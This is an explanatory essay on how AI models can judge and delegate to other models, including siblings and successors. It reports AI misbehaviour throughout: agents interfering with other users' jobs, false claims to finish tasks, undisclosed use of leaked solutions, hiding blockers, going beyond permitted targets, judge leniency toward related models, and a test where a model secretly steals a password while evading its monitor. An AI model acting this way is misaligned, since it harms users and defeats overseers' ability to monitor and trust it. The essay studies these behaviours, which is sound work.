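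A tester could run the same tasks through the API and change only one sentence of the prompt, telling the model that it is the most capable available, that it is the least capable, or nothing about its rank. They would then compare how many tasks the model solves, how often it gives up, and how readily it accepts both true and false corrections. The experiment should include false ranks, such as telling a Haiku that it is the strongest model. If the Haiku then gives up less often, it may solve more tasks, which would show that the sentence helped, or only make more errors, which would show that the sentence made it overconfident.

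## How far should models rely on one another in shared work?

An orchestrator often has to choose a model for a task before it has seen any of that model's work. It may have only a name, a reputation or a short description. Keeping the task is also a choice, and may be the worse one, so the orchestrator needs a rough estimate of how likely each model is to succeed, including itself. It should delegate when:

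(other model's chance of success − own chance) × value of success > cost of delegating

Suppose success is worth $1 and delegating costs 5 cents in computing time and checking. An orchestrator with a 60% chance of succeeding on its own should then delegate only to a model with a better than 65% chance. This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, so the orchestrator should require a bigger advantage if the other model's failures would be harder to notice or do more damage.

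### Agent cards and signatures

An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks with tools. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a set of rules for how one agent finds another and gives it work. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website, which the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* compares to a business card. Other agents read the card's list of skills when choosing where to send work (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

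A card's standard fields include the agent's name, description, provider, version number, web addresses and skills, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. Each skill has a description and keywords, and may have example requests. A separate "capabilities" field covers technical features, such as whether the agent can send its answer in pieces. Google Cloud describes skills as things the agent "is likely to succeed at", but the card has no standard field for test results.

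A2A has no standard field for an agent's underlying model, and the version number refers to the agent. Ghumare notes that A2A keeps an agent's model, tools, memory and plans hidden from the agents that delegate work to it. An orchestrator may therefore be unable to tell whether another agent runs on the same model, a different model from the same developer or a competitor's model. It may also not detect when the agent's owner replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5.

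A publisher can sign its card. Software converts the card to a standard form, so that the same contents always produce the same text, and then computes a signature from that text with the publisher's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the card has changed since. This guards against a forgery that Ghumare describes in the second part of the guide, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where the work goes.

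A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact card. The orchestrator still has to find out who holds the key and whether to trust them. Even then, the card's claims may be false, because a legitimate publisher can sign a card that exaggerates what its agent can do (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, *We Have All the Cards*, 2026).

Researchers searched 36.1 million internet domains for cards describing AI agents and found 310 valid ones. Two reviewers classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, claimed 94.7% accuracy, and included the instruction that "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A signature would have helped identify who wrote the card but wouldn't have shown that its claims were true. The reviewers judged only the text and didn't run the agents,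 so some of the benign cards may also contain false claims.

Orchestrators could have another model screen the cards, but the results vary greatly by model. GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the benign ones. Benign cards were so much more common that more than a third of its warnings were still false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, which would shut out almost half of the honest agents.

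A claim of high accuracy is evidence that an agent is good only if good agents make it more often than bad ones. Suppose half of the available agents are good, and all of the good ones claim 95% accuracy. If all of the bad ones claim it too, an agent that makes the claim still has a 50% chance of being good. If only one bad agent in five makes it, the chance is 83%. Anyone can easily write such a claim, so an unsupported one should barely change the orchestrator's estimate.

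*TessIndex* (2026) proposes testing agents' claims and attaching tamper-resistant receipts to them. That would make false claims harder to publish, but a receipt would be useful only if the test resembled the task and the owner hadn't changed the agent since. An orchestrator that keeps records of past jobs can also use signatures to link them to a publisher's key, so it won't confuse one company's agent with another's.

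### Updating trust after a trial

Suppose a model succeeds at a kind of task 60% of the time, and its sibling's reputation suggests a rate of 70%. The model has to decide how firmly to believe in the 70%. It can use a beta distribution, which represents a belief about an unknown success rate as if it came from a number of earlier successes and failures. Beta(7, 3) represents a belief as strong as seven successes and three failures would justify. Its average is 70%, which is higher than the model's own 60%, so the model should delegate if doing so has no drawbacks.

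The model then gives its sibling a trial and adds the results to the two numbers:

estimated success rate = (7 + successes) / (10 + number of trial tasks)

The sibling succeeds on four of ten tasks. The belief becomes Beta(11, 9), and the sibling's estimated success rate falls to 11/20, or 55%. Delegation is no longer worthwhile, since the model succeeds 60% of the time by itself.

The result depends on how much weight the reputation had, as the same trial shows with other weights:

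| Weight of the 70% reputation | Estimate after 4 successes in 10 | Delegate at no cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trials | 45% | No |
| 10 trials | 55% | No |
| 20 trials | 60% | No difference |
| 100 trials | 67% | Yes |

A success rate from a large test on nearly identical tasks might deserve a weight of 100 trials. A line in an agent card deserves very little weight, and a family name such as Claude perhaps a bit more. Published benchmark scores deserve more weight than names, since Shan and colleagues ranked new systems most accurately when they used those scores. Nobody seems to have measured the right weight for each kind of evidence, so the figure of ten trials is only an illustration.

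The trial leaves considerable doubt. The model should have given a 77% chance before the trial that its sibling's true success rate was above 60%, and it should still give a 33% chance afterwards. More trials might lead it to switch back.

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how much work is left. If the Beta(7, 3) belief is right, the sibling has only about an 11% chance of doing badly enough to change the decision. Averaged over all possible results, the trial adds about one success per hundred later tasks. A model should test the sibling's reputation if it has thousands of tasks left, but act on it if only one small task remains. If the model can check the answers, it can use the first ten real tasks as the trial, which may then require almost no extra work.

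If the sibling's owner updates its underlying model, the old results are weaker evidence about the new one. The orchestrator could halve both parameters, turning Beta(11, 9) into Beta(5.5, 4.5). The estimate stays at 55% but has the weight of ten trials instead of twenty, so new results will change it faster.

The model should scrutinize its estimate of its own success just as closely, since Barkan and colleagues found models overconfident about programming tasks. It could make a fairer comparison by trying the same ten tasks itself. Knowing the other model's name can still help after the model decides to delegate, since Choi and colleagues found that models explained problems better to some weak solvers when they knew which model they were helping.

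### Learning which tasks to pass on

A model with a 60% success rate may be almost certain to solve some problems and have no chance with others. If it compared only its average with another model's, it would keep or delegate all of them. It would do better to delegate only the ones it can't solve.

To teach small models to make this choice, Yang and colleagues first had each model try every maths problem five times and counted a problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving it a point for keeping a solvable problem or passing on an unsolvable one, and taking a point away otherwise.

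After this training, Qwen3-4B chose correctly 87.8% of the time, about nine percentage points more often than a version trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations. Reinforcement learning also preserved the models' maths ability on average, while models trained to imitate only the correct labels kept just a third or so of theirs. That is a serious flaw, because such a model gets worse at the problems it is supposed to solve itself.

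The researchers then let two of the trained models pass maths problems to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model in the same family. The table gives the share of problems answered correctly.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Solve everything itself | 60% | 69% |
| Pass on the same number of problems, chosen at random | 65% | 72% |
| Choose which problems to pass on | 73% | 80% |
| Pass on everything | 86% | 86% |

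The random results imply that the small models handed roughly a fifth of the problems to the larger model. By choosing those problems well, they got between half and two thirds of the improvement they would have got from handing over every problem. Handing over every problem was still the most accurate method, so the training is useful mainly when the larger model is expensive or slow.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models had learned about themselves or only which problems are hard for language models in general. They compared each model's choices on programming problems with its own success rate and with that of OLMoE, a small model from another developer. The choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate after allowing for OLMoE's, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's after allowing for the model's own. This is good evidence that the models learned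 something about themselves, although a closely related model would have provided a stricter test than OLMoE.

A model also shouldn't rely on a sibling's judgment to decide what it can do itself. When the researchers used choices trained for Qwen3-8B to decide which problems Qwen3-1.7B should keep, the smaller model kept about 11 percentage points more than it could solve. With choices trained for its own ability, the difference was close to zero.

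This training covers only half of an orchestrator's decision. It rewarded a model for handing off any problem it couldn't solve, even if the larger model couldn't solve it either. The small models treated the larger one as more capable without testing it, which was reasonable in this case. An orchestrator choosing among unfamiliar agents can't assume they are more capable, so it also needs results from trials of those agents.

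### Grading another model's work

The trial in the worked example depends on accurate grading. If the grader had counted one of the sibling's failures as a success, the estimate would have been 60%, and the model would have had no reason to stop delegating. Two such mistakes would have made it 65%. Tasks such as programming often come with automatic checks, but the orchestrator may have to grade an essay or a plan itself, and models may favour their own answers or those of related models.

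Panickssery and colleagues reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that GPT-4 preferred its own news summary in 59.3% of comparisons and the other summary in 18.0%, with the rest ambiguous. GPT-3.5 preferred its own only 30.2% of the time, but after training on 500 examples of recognising its own summaries, it preferred them 85.1% of the time. This suggested that recognising its own text leads a model to favour it. However, training GPT-3.5 to compare summary lengths also raised its preference for its own summaries, to 48.7%, so recognition may not explain the whole increase.

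Early tests like this couldn't distinguish favouritism from a real difference in quality. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be judging them correctly.

A better test holds the answer fixed and changes the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even if its answers rarely came first. Neither the order of the answers nor each judge's general generosity explained the difference, and removing the scoring guidelines didn't weaken it.

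Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used the same idea to test whether models favour other models in their family. They studied Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no model judged its own answers. Comparing how each judge treated different families made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family, each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judges than from the others.

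Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Text from a model's own family was considerably more predictable to it, and the effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for predictability, though this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause. The models are also old, and their judgments were unreliable even apart from family, since they picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped. An orchestrator should therefore have each comparison graded in both orders, preferably by models from several families.

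Models seem to stop favouring their own work when there is no writing to recognise. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rated all the selections. The ingredients were prewritten sentences, so judges couldn't respond to another model's prose style. Most models gave their own selections higher scores, but mainly because some models chose better ingredients. After accounting for quality and each judge's strictness, the researchers found no general preference among the models for their own selections. This fits the idea that models favour familiar text.

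### Names and labels

The bias returned when Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, and all ten judges favoured them. Who had actually made the selection had almost no effect.

In the medical test, by contrast, showing the names of the models that wrote the answers slightly reduced favouritism. The form of the label may explain the difference. A judge that sees "your own selection" knows the work is its own, but a judge that sees a name must also know what it is called, and many models don't know their own version. A name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour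 itself and Gemini seemed to do the opposite.

Labels can also affect how a model judges people. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), Germani and Spitale asked four models how far they agreed with statements on social, political and health topics. The models' ratings were very similar when the researchers gave no author. When the researchers attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with them less. The effect was particularly strong in DeepSeek's model, which is Chinese.

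When authorship is unlabelled, models may favour machine-written text in general. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between items such as products and academic papers, based on descriptions written by either people or language models. The models tended to choose the items described by language models. But another study that Chae and colleagues cite found that judges rated work more highly when its label named a human author rather than a language model. An orchestrator could therefore be drawn to an agent's polished description of its own skills, yet rate the same agent's work lower if it were labelled "written by AI".

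Hiding names from the grader removes the effect of labels, but a grader can still favour familiar writing. The best way to grade a trial is with a check that doesn't depend on a model's taste, such as running the program. If a model has to grade the trial, someone should also give it some of the orchestrator's own answers, unlabelled, and compare its scores with those of graders from other model families.

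### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

An orchestrator can choose good models and still get a bad result, because models that rely on one another's work may leave it unchecked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same Claude model. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who worked in separate conversations and shared their files.

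In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test, and nobody else, would already cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

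The teams usually accepted more. With Mythos Preview, an early release of Anthropic's Mythos model, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in another kind of team.

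The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. On average across models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a safety scale from 0 to 1. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference by 84%, to 0.039. The same behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task, where they explained it consistently only for Opus 4.7.

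Every member ran on the same weights, so a programmer might reasonably have expected its colleagues to care about patients as much as it did. But even if siblings do share values, that doesn't establish who is doing which job, and if each one relies on the others to run the final test, nobody runs it.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety. Making one of them the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification made the programmers' individual decisions more cautious but didn't make them test more, so it seems to have helped differently from the lead.

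These experiments used only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one, although a more cautious program costs the hospital more. Even so, the results for the safety lead suggest that an orchestrator should assign somebody to test the whole job when it delegates the parts.

### Agents working for different people

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each worked for a different person but had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that received everyone's requests.

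In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs, and the shared budget couldn't pay for every job. A coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. As the teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

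Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well while its agents treat individual users badly. An agent deciding whether to rely on a colleague should consider both the group's results and how the colleague treats individual users.

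Communication didn't always help. In the clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could message each other and 81.0% when they could use only the calendar and shared notes. In 80% of the cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls and the Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the necessary facts by the end. The messaging team's success rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, when agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

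Messages between agents can also be false. In a setting where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, 58% of runs with Opus 5 teams and 53% with Sonnet 5 teams contained at least one claim about a person that the agent had no information to support. Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones, so favouritism towards its own family could have made the counts too low. An agent that receives such a claim from a sibling should ask for its source, as it would with a stranger.

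A true message is also useless if the other agent acts before reading it. Each of these groups included a person with a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. In nearly all the runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking, but the agent received the request in time in only 47% to 67% of those runs. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs without changes, 45.5% met the request. Letting only a lead agent place the order raised this only slightly, to 47.4%, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

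## Should a model expect its successors and siblings to think as it does?

A model with no record of another model's work can still guess how that model behaves by assuming the two are alike. Opus 5, which has never observed Opus 5.5, might assume that its successor is about as honest as it is, has the same values and would treat an awkward request the same way. That assumption would save a lot of checking if it were true, but whether it is depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from things that related models share.

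### What related models share

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share all their weights. A successor shares less with its predecessor, but Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 still learned from much of the same text through similar methods. Claude's constitution guided the training of both, and they have the same name.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a theory under which even a model's name could matter. It argues that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum argument requires some idea of what the people in it want. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. A person using Claude is mostly talking to that character, and its traits explain much of what Claude does.

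Some patterns of internal activity appear when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people, and when researchers add the same patterns artificially, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive. This suggests that post-training doesn't build the Assistant from nothing, but draws on what the model learned about characters from books and forums. Two models with different weights could therefore behave alike because both draw on a similar character.

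Text about a character can also shape how a model plays that character. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A new Claude model is trained on a lot of text about older Claude models and may pick up their traits in a similar way. Marks and colleagues suggest that successive generations may be building a shared idea of what an AI assistant is.

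*The Artificial Self*, a paper on AI identity, adds that models from one family can have more reliably aligned preferences than an arbitrary group of people, which would make it easier for them to work together. But the paper's comparison is with people, and a model choosing between a sibling and a rival company's model needs to compare how similar each one is to itself.

Many of the reasons to expect similarity within a model family also apply to models from rival developers. GPT and Claude models learn from much of the same public text, including text about each other, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models from different developers tend to misbehave in the same situations. A model should therefore expect some resemblance to any AI assistant, and more to models in its own family only to the extent that their developer's own data and training make them alike.

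### Is a successor the same AI?

The answer depends on what counts as the AI. *The Artificial Self* lists several possibilities, including the weights, the character, a single conversation, all the copies running at once, and the lineage of models with one name. Opus 5.5 is a replacement for Opus 5 if Opus 5 is its weights, but the next stage of the same thing if Opus 5 is part of a lineage. A model that identified with its weights might try to stop its developer from replacing them, but it would not have that reason to resist if it identified with its lineage.

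Researchers on the same project tested which of these descriptions models accept. They gave 13 models a system prompt describing one of six identities, then asked them to rate a switch to each of the others. The models chose to keep their assigned identity 75% to 96% of the time, depending on the identity. When the prompt gave only a name and the words "an AI assistant", they preferred to switch 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 rated the character identity highest.

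Claude Opus 3 and Opus 4 liked the lineage identity more than later Claude models did. One explanation the researchers offer is that newer models have read more about how Claude versions differ. If so, models may find it harder to see other versions as the same AI once they know more about them.

These ratings show what a model will accept about itself, and one paragraph of instructions changed them. A model that calls its successor "still me" may only be repeating its prompt, so the statement is not evidence that the two models behave alike.

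Two models with exactly the same character would still be separate agents. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern. The separation also matters for trust, because a user may have lied to Mythos and not to Fable, in which case Mythos could pass on something false without any intent to deceive.

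### Measured changes between versions

Successive versions often differ in traits that a model might assume they share, such as honesty. On MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The drop came from system prompts that told it to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, Mythos 5.1 recognised that the claims were false but considered them "low-harm", and it went along. If its predecessor, Mythos 5, had used its own honesty to predict that of Mythos 5.1, the prediction would have been too optimistic.

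Mythos 5.1 was more honest in other ways. In Anthropic's simulated sessions, it falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models, and it misreported the contents of files and requests significantly less often. Overall, it showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. A model that predicted its successor would be uniformly more or less honest would therefore get some of these results wrong.

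In another test, Anthropic left the solution to a programming task where the model could find it. Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 did this more often and Opus 4.8 less often, so the rate fell and then rose across the Opus models. The samples were small, but they show no steady trend that a model could use to predict the rate for the next Opus.

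OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a much larger change. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the finished product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If Sol had described Astra by analogy with itself, it would have warned users about a fault that the test didn't find in Astra.

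OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the next release did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. The new models were more likely to leave out of their reports an obstacle that had stopped their work, such as a missing file. Results on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests were about the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on "Blocker Deception".

Developers also work on the failures they notice. OpenAI designed its test of overstepping partly in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a model has read about a weakness in its own generation, its developer has probably read about it too and tried to fix it. The successor's new weaknesses aren't in any text the older model could have learned from.

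The persona theory itself gives a reason to expect abrupt differences. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained models to insert security flaws into simple programs, and the models began to express a wish to harm people. Their explanation is that someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in general, so training on such code makes the whole character more malicious. When the prompts openly asked for insecure code, training on the same code didn't have this effect. Two versions could therefore learn from almost the same examples and end up with different characters because their prompts were worded differently.

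A successor may also learn its predecessors' least typical behaviour, since people write most about dramatic cases. *The Artificial Self* describes an experiment that appeared to show that AI systems would lie to protect their values. Transcripts from it later got into the training data of newer models, and early versions of those models brought up details from the experiment's fictional scenario and adopted some of the unwanted values. The older model had influenced the newer ones, but not by making them behave as it ordinarily did.

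Marks and colleagues don't know how completely the Assistant character explains what a model does. Extensive post-training might create goals or habits that don't belong to any character. They saw no sign of their theory becoming less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could become less useful in future. A model that used the theory to predict a distant successor would therefore be using it where it is least certain to hold.

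A model can much more safely expect a sibling with the same weights to think as it does, as Anthropic assumed with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the two may still behave differently. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic tested the products with their safeguards on. Fable 5.1 passed blocked cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and blocked questions about biology or AI research to Opus 5. Its scores got slightly worse on several measures when a less aligned model took over. Mythos 5.1, which ran without the cybersecurity filters, was slightly more willing to help with forbidden hacking. These differences are small, so shared weights are still a fairly reliable basis for the expectation, but neither sibling could have predicted the differences from the weights.

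Opus 5 can reasonably expect Opus 5.5 to have a similar manner and profess similar values. It has much less reason to expect any particular failure to occur at the same rate, and a user who asks about a successor's honesty usually wants to know about failures.

### Judging copies and successors

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to treat other Claude models more favorably on the assumption that they think as it does. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to evaluate and monitor other models, including its own copies and successors, as instructed and without special leniency. When Claude helps develop a new model, it should follow the intentions of the people responsible and not steer the model towards its own views or try to preserve its own traits.

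Claude can treat other agents, including copies of itself, as colleagues. Anthropic recommends courtesy, reasonable good faith, and enough caution to notice when a colleague is mistaken or behaving badly. If other agents, even copies, drift towards something harmful, Claude shouldn't go along with them.

These rules exist mainly because Anthropic's training methods are imperfect. Any Claude model could have mistaken beliefs or harmful values without being aware of it, so people need to be able to find and correct such faults. A model that assumed its successor was good because it thought itself good would hide the faults they shared. Anthropic also points out that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so a consistent mistake adds up across many conversations.

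This correlation can make a review useless. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10% of its reports. If an independent reviewer misses a tenth of those mistakes, 1% of the reports still contain a serious mistake after review. If the reviewer is a copy that overlooks everything the author overlooked, the figure stays at 10%, even if the copy is completely impartial.

Anthropic already relies on a model's judgments of its successor. In the simulated sessions with Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 was both an investigator, setting up situations and probing the new model's behaviour, and the judge that scored the results. If Mythos 5 had been lenient, Mythos 5.1 would have looked safer than it was.

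Anthropic measures leniency by having models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading answers and unauthorised actions. It tells the grader either that Claude produced the transcript or that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 gave slightly better marks, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when told the author was Claude. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

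A bias of a tenth of a point is unlikely to make a badly behaved model look well behaved. But the bias had apparently disappeared for several releases before returning, so finding no bias in one judge doesn't show that the next will be unbiased. Mythos 5 showed no clear bias when Anthropic used it to judge Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to judge a later model, it would need to allow for a small bias, especially when comparing that model with competitors whose scores were close.

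A judge could also overcorrect and mark its relatives down to seem impartial. That would also mislead Anthropic, which could then reject the safer of two models. Hiding the author's name would help against both errors, but not against blind spots that the judge shares with its relatives.

### Trusting a more capable successor

A model also can't predict exactly what a much more capable successor will do. Similarly, an amateur chess player can predict that a strong program will win but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict the moves would play as well as the program. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares argue that any agent must reason about a smarter successor in this abstract way. They add that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't describe such reasoning, because under that theory an agent works out the expected result of each possible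 action in detail.

The amateur's prediction works only because the amateur knows the program is trying to win. If someone had secretly set it to lose, its skill would make a loss just as certain. So the more able a successor is, the more important it is to know its goals, and its ability doesn't reveal them.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied this kind of trust in a setting simple enough for mathematical proof. Imagine an agent that takes an action only after proving that it is safe. The agent wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same formal system, meaning the same axioms and rules of proof. The successor just finds proofs faster. This ought to be the easiest case, since the successor has the same goal and reasons in the same way. Yet the agent can't approve it in general:

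1. The agent knows the successor's design, so it can prove that whenever the successor takes an action, the formal system contains a proof that the action is safe.
2. It can't predict which actions the successor will take. It therefore needs a general principle that an action really is safe whenever the system proves it safe.
3. Löb's theorem, from 1955, restricts such principles. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can already prove the statement itself.
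4. The agent can therefore have the principle only for actions that it can already prove safe one at a time, which would require it to foresee the successor's actions in detail.

In symbols, where T is the formal system and P is any statement:

if T proves (Provable(P) → P), then T proves P

An agent can't avoid this by adding the missing principle to T. If T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable, then by the theorem, T could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so its proofs of safety would be worthless.

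The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a strong system can sometimes prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. The successor would then need an even weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

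Unlimited trust is dangerous too. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a puzzle in which an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. The agent may leave this to its successor if it can prove that the successor will make sure the button gets pressed. If every generation can trust the next completely, each one leaves the button for its successor and nobody ever presses it. The Claude programmers failed in a similar way when they left the final test of the sepsis program to one another.

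Language models don't decide what to do by formal proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly prevent Opus 5 from trusting Opus 5.5. Fallenstein and Soares didn't expect real agents to rely entirely on proofs either. They used proofs as the best available model of reasoning about an agent without predicting its every step.

Later work replaced proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes a method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. A reasoner using this method learns to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, if it learned that its later self would give a statement a probability of at least 80%, it would raise its own to about 80% or more. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the trust is approximate and never amounts to certainty.

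This result makes progress on the original puzzle but offers little reassurance about a new Claude model. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and only for a single reasoner that keeps the same method as it gets more time to think. Retraining a model changes the method. The result also concerns beliefs about mathematics, and a successor with excellent beliefs could still have bad goals.

For current models, the problem arises mainly in monitoring. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to do a software job on a real Linux machine and to secretly complete a harmful second task, such as stealing a password. The older Opus 4.8 watched everything it did and wrote. Mythos 5.1 completed the second task undetected about 13% of the time when it reasoned at length first, and about 22% of the time when it didn't. Anthropic had searched for the prompts that made it stealthiest, so these figures measure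 its ability to evade the monitor, not how often it would try. They were still the highest for any model Anthropic had released. A monitor that assumed its successor thought as it did would presumably catch even less.

An older model can sometimes check a newer model's work without understanding the newer model. If its successor writes a computer-checkable mathematical proof, the older model can verify it with a small, trusted program without knowing how the successor found it. Nobody has a comparable program for checking whether a successor is honest.

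### Cooperating with a near-copy

Resemblance matters in a different way when two models have to choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

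Now suppose that a model expects the other player to make the same choice with probability p, whichever choice that is. If the model cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability p, and the expected payoff is 3p. If the model defects, the other player defects with probability p and cooperates otherwise:

expected payoff of defecting = 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, so when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

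| Chance of the same choice | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 71.4% | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| 95% | 2.85 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Two models with the same weights and prompt might well pass this threshold, but Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 might not. Different instructions could lower p even for exact copies.

The value of p is easy to misjudge because two models can agree often even when neither one's choice is evidence about the other's. Suppose a model knows that it and its copy each cooperate 90% of the time, and that chance decides each choice separately. Because both usually cooperate, they will make the same choice 82% of the time, which looks high enough to justify cooperating. But the copy is 90% likely to cooperate whatever the model does, so defecting earns 4.6 points on average and cooperating only 2.7.

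If a model doesn't know its own tendency, its choice is good evidence of what its copy will do. Suppose it thinks that models with its weights are equally likely to be the kind that cooperates 95% of the time or the kind that cooperates 5% of the time. Whichever choice it makes, there is a 90.5% chance that its copy makes the same one, so cooperating earns 2.7 points on average and defecting earns 1.4. The weak self-knowledge of current models therefore makes the argument for cooperating stronger.

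Evidential decision theory accepts this argument because it judges an action by what one should expect to happen given that one takes it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. On this view, the copy has some probability q of cooperating, and nothing the model does now can change it. Cooperating then earns 3q and defecting earns 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q points whatever q is. A causal theorist can accept that p is 95% and still reject the table, because it treats evidence about the copy's choice as influence over that choice.

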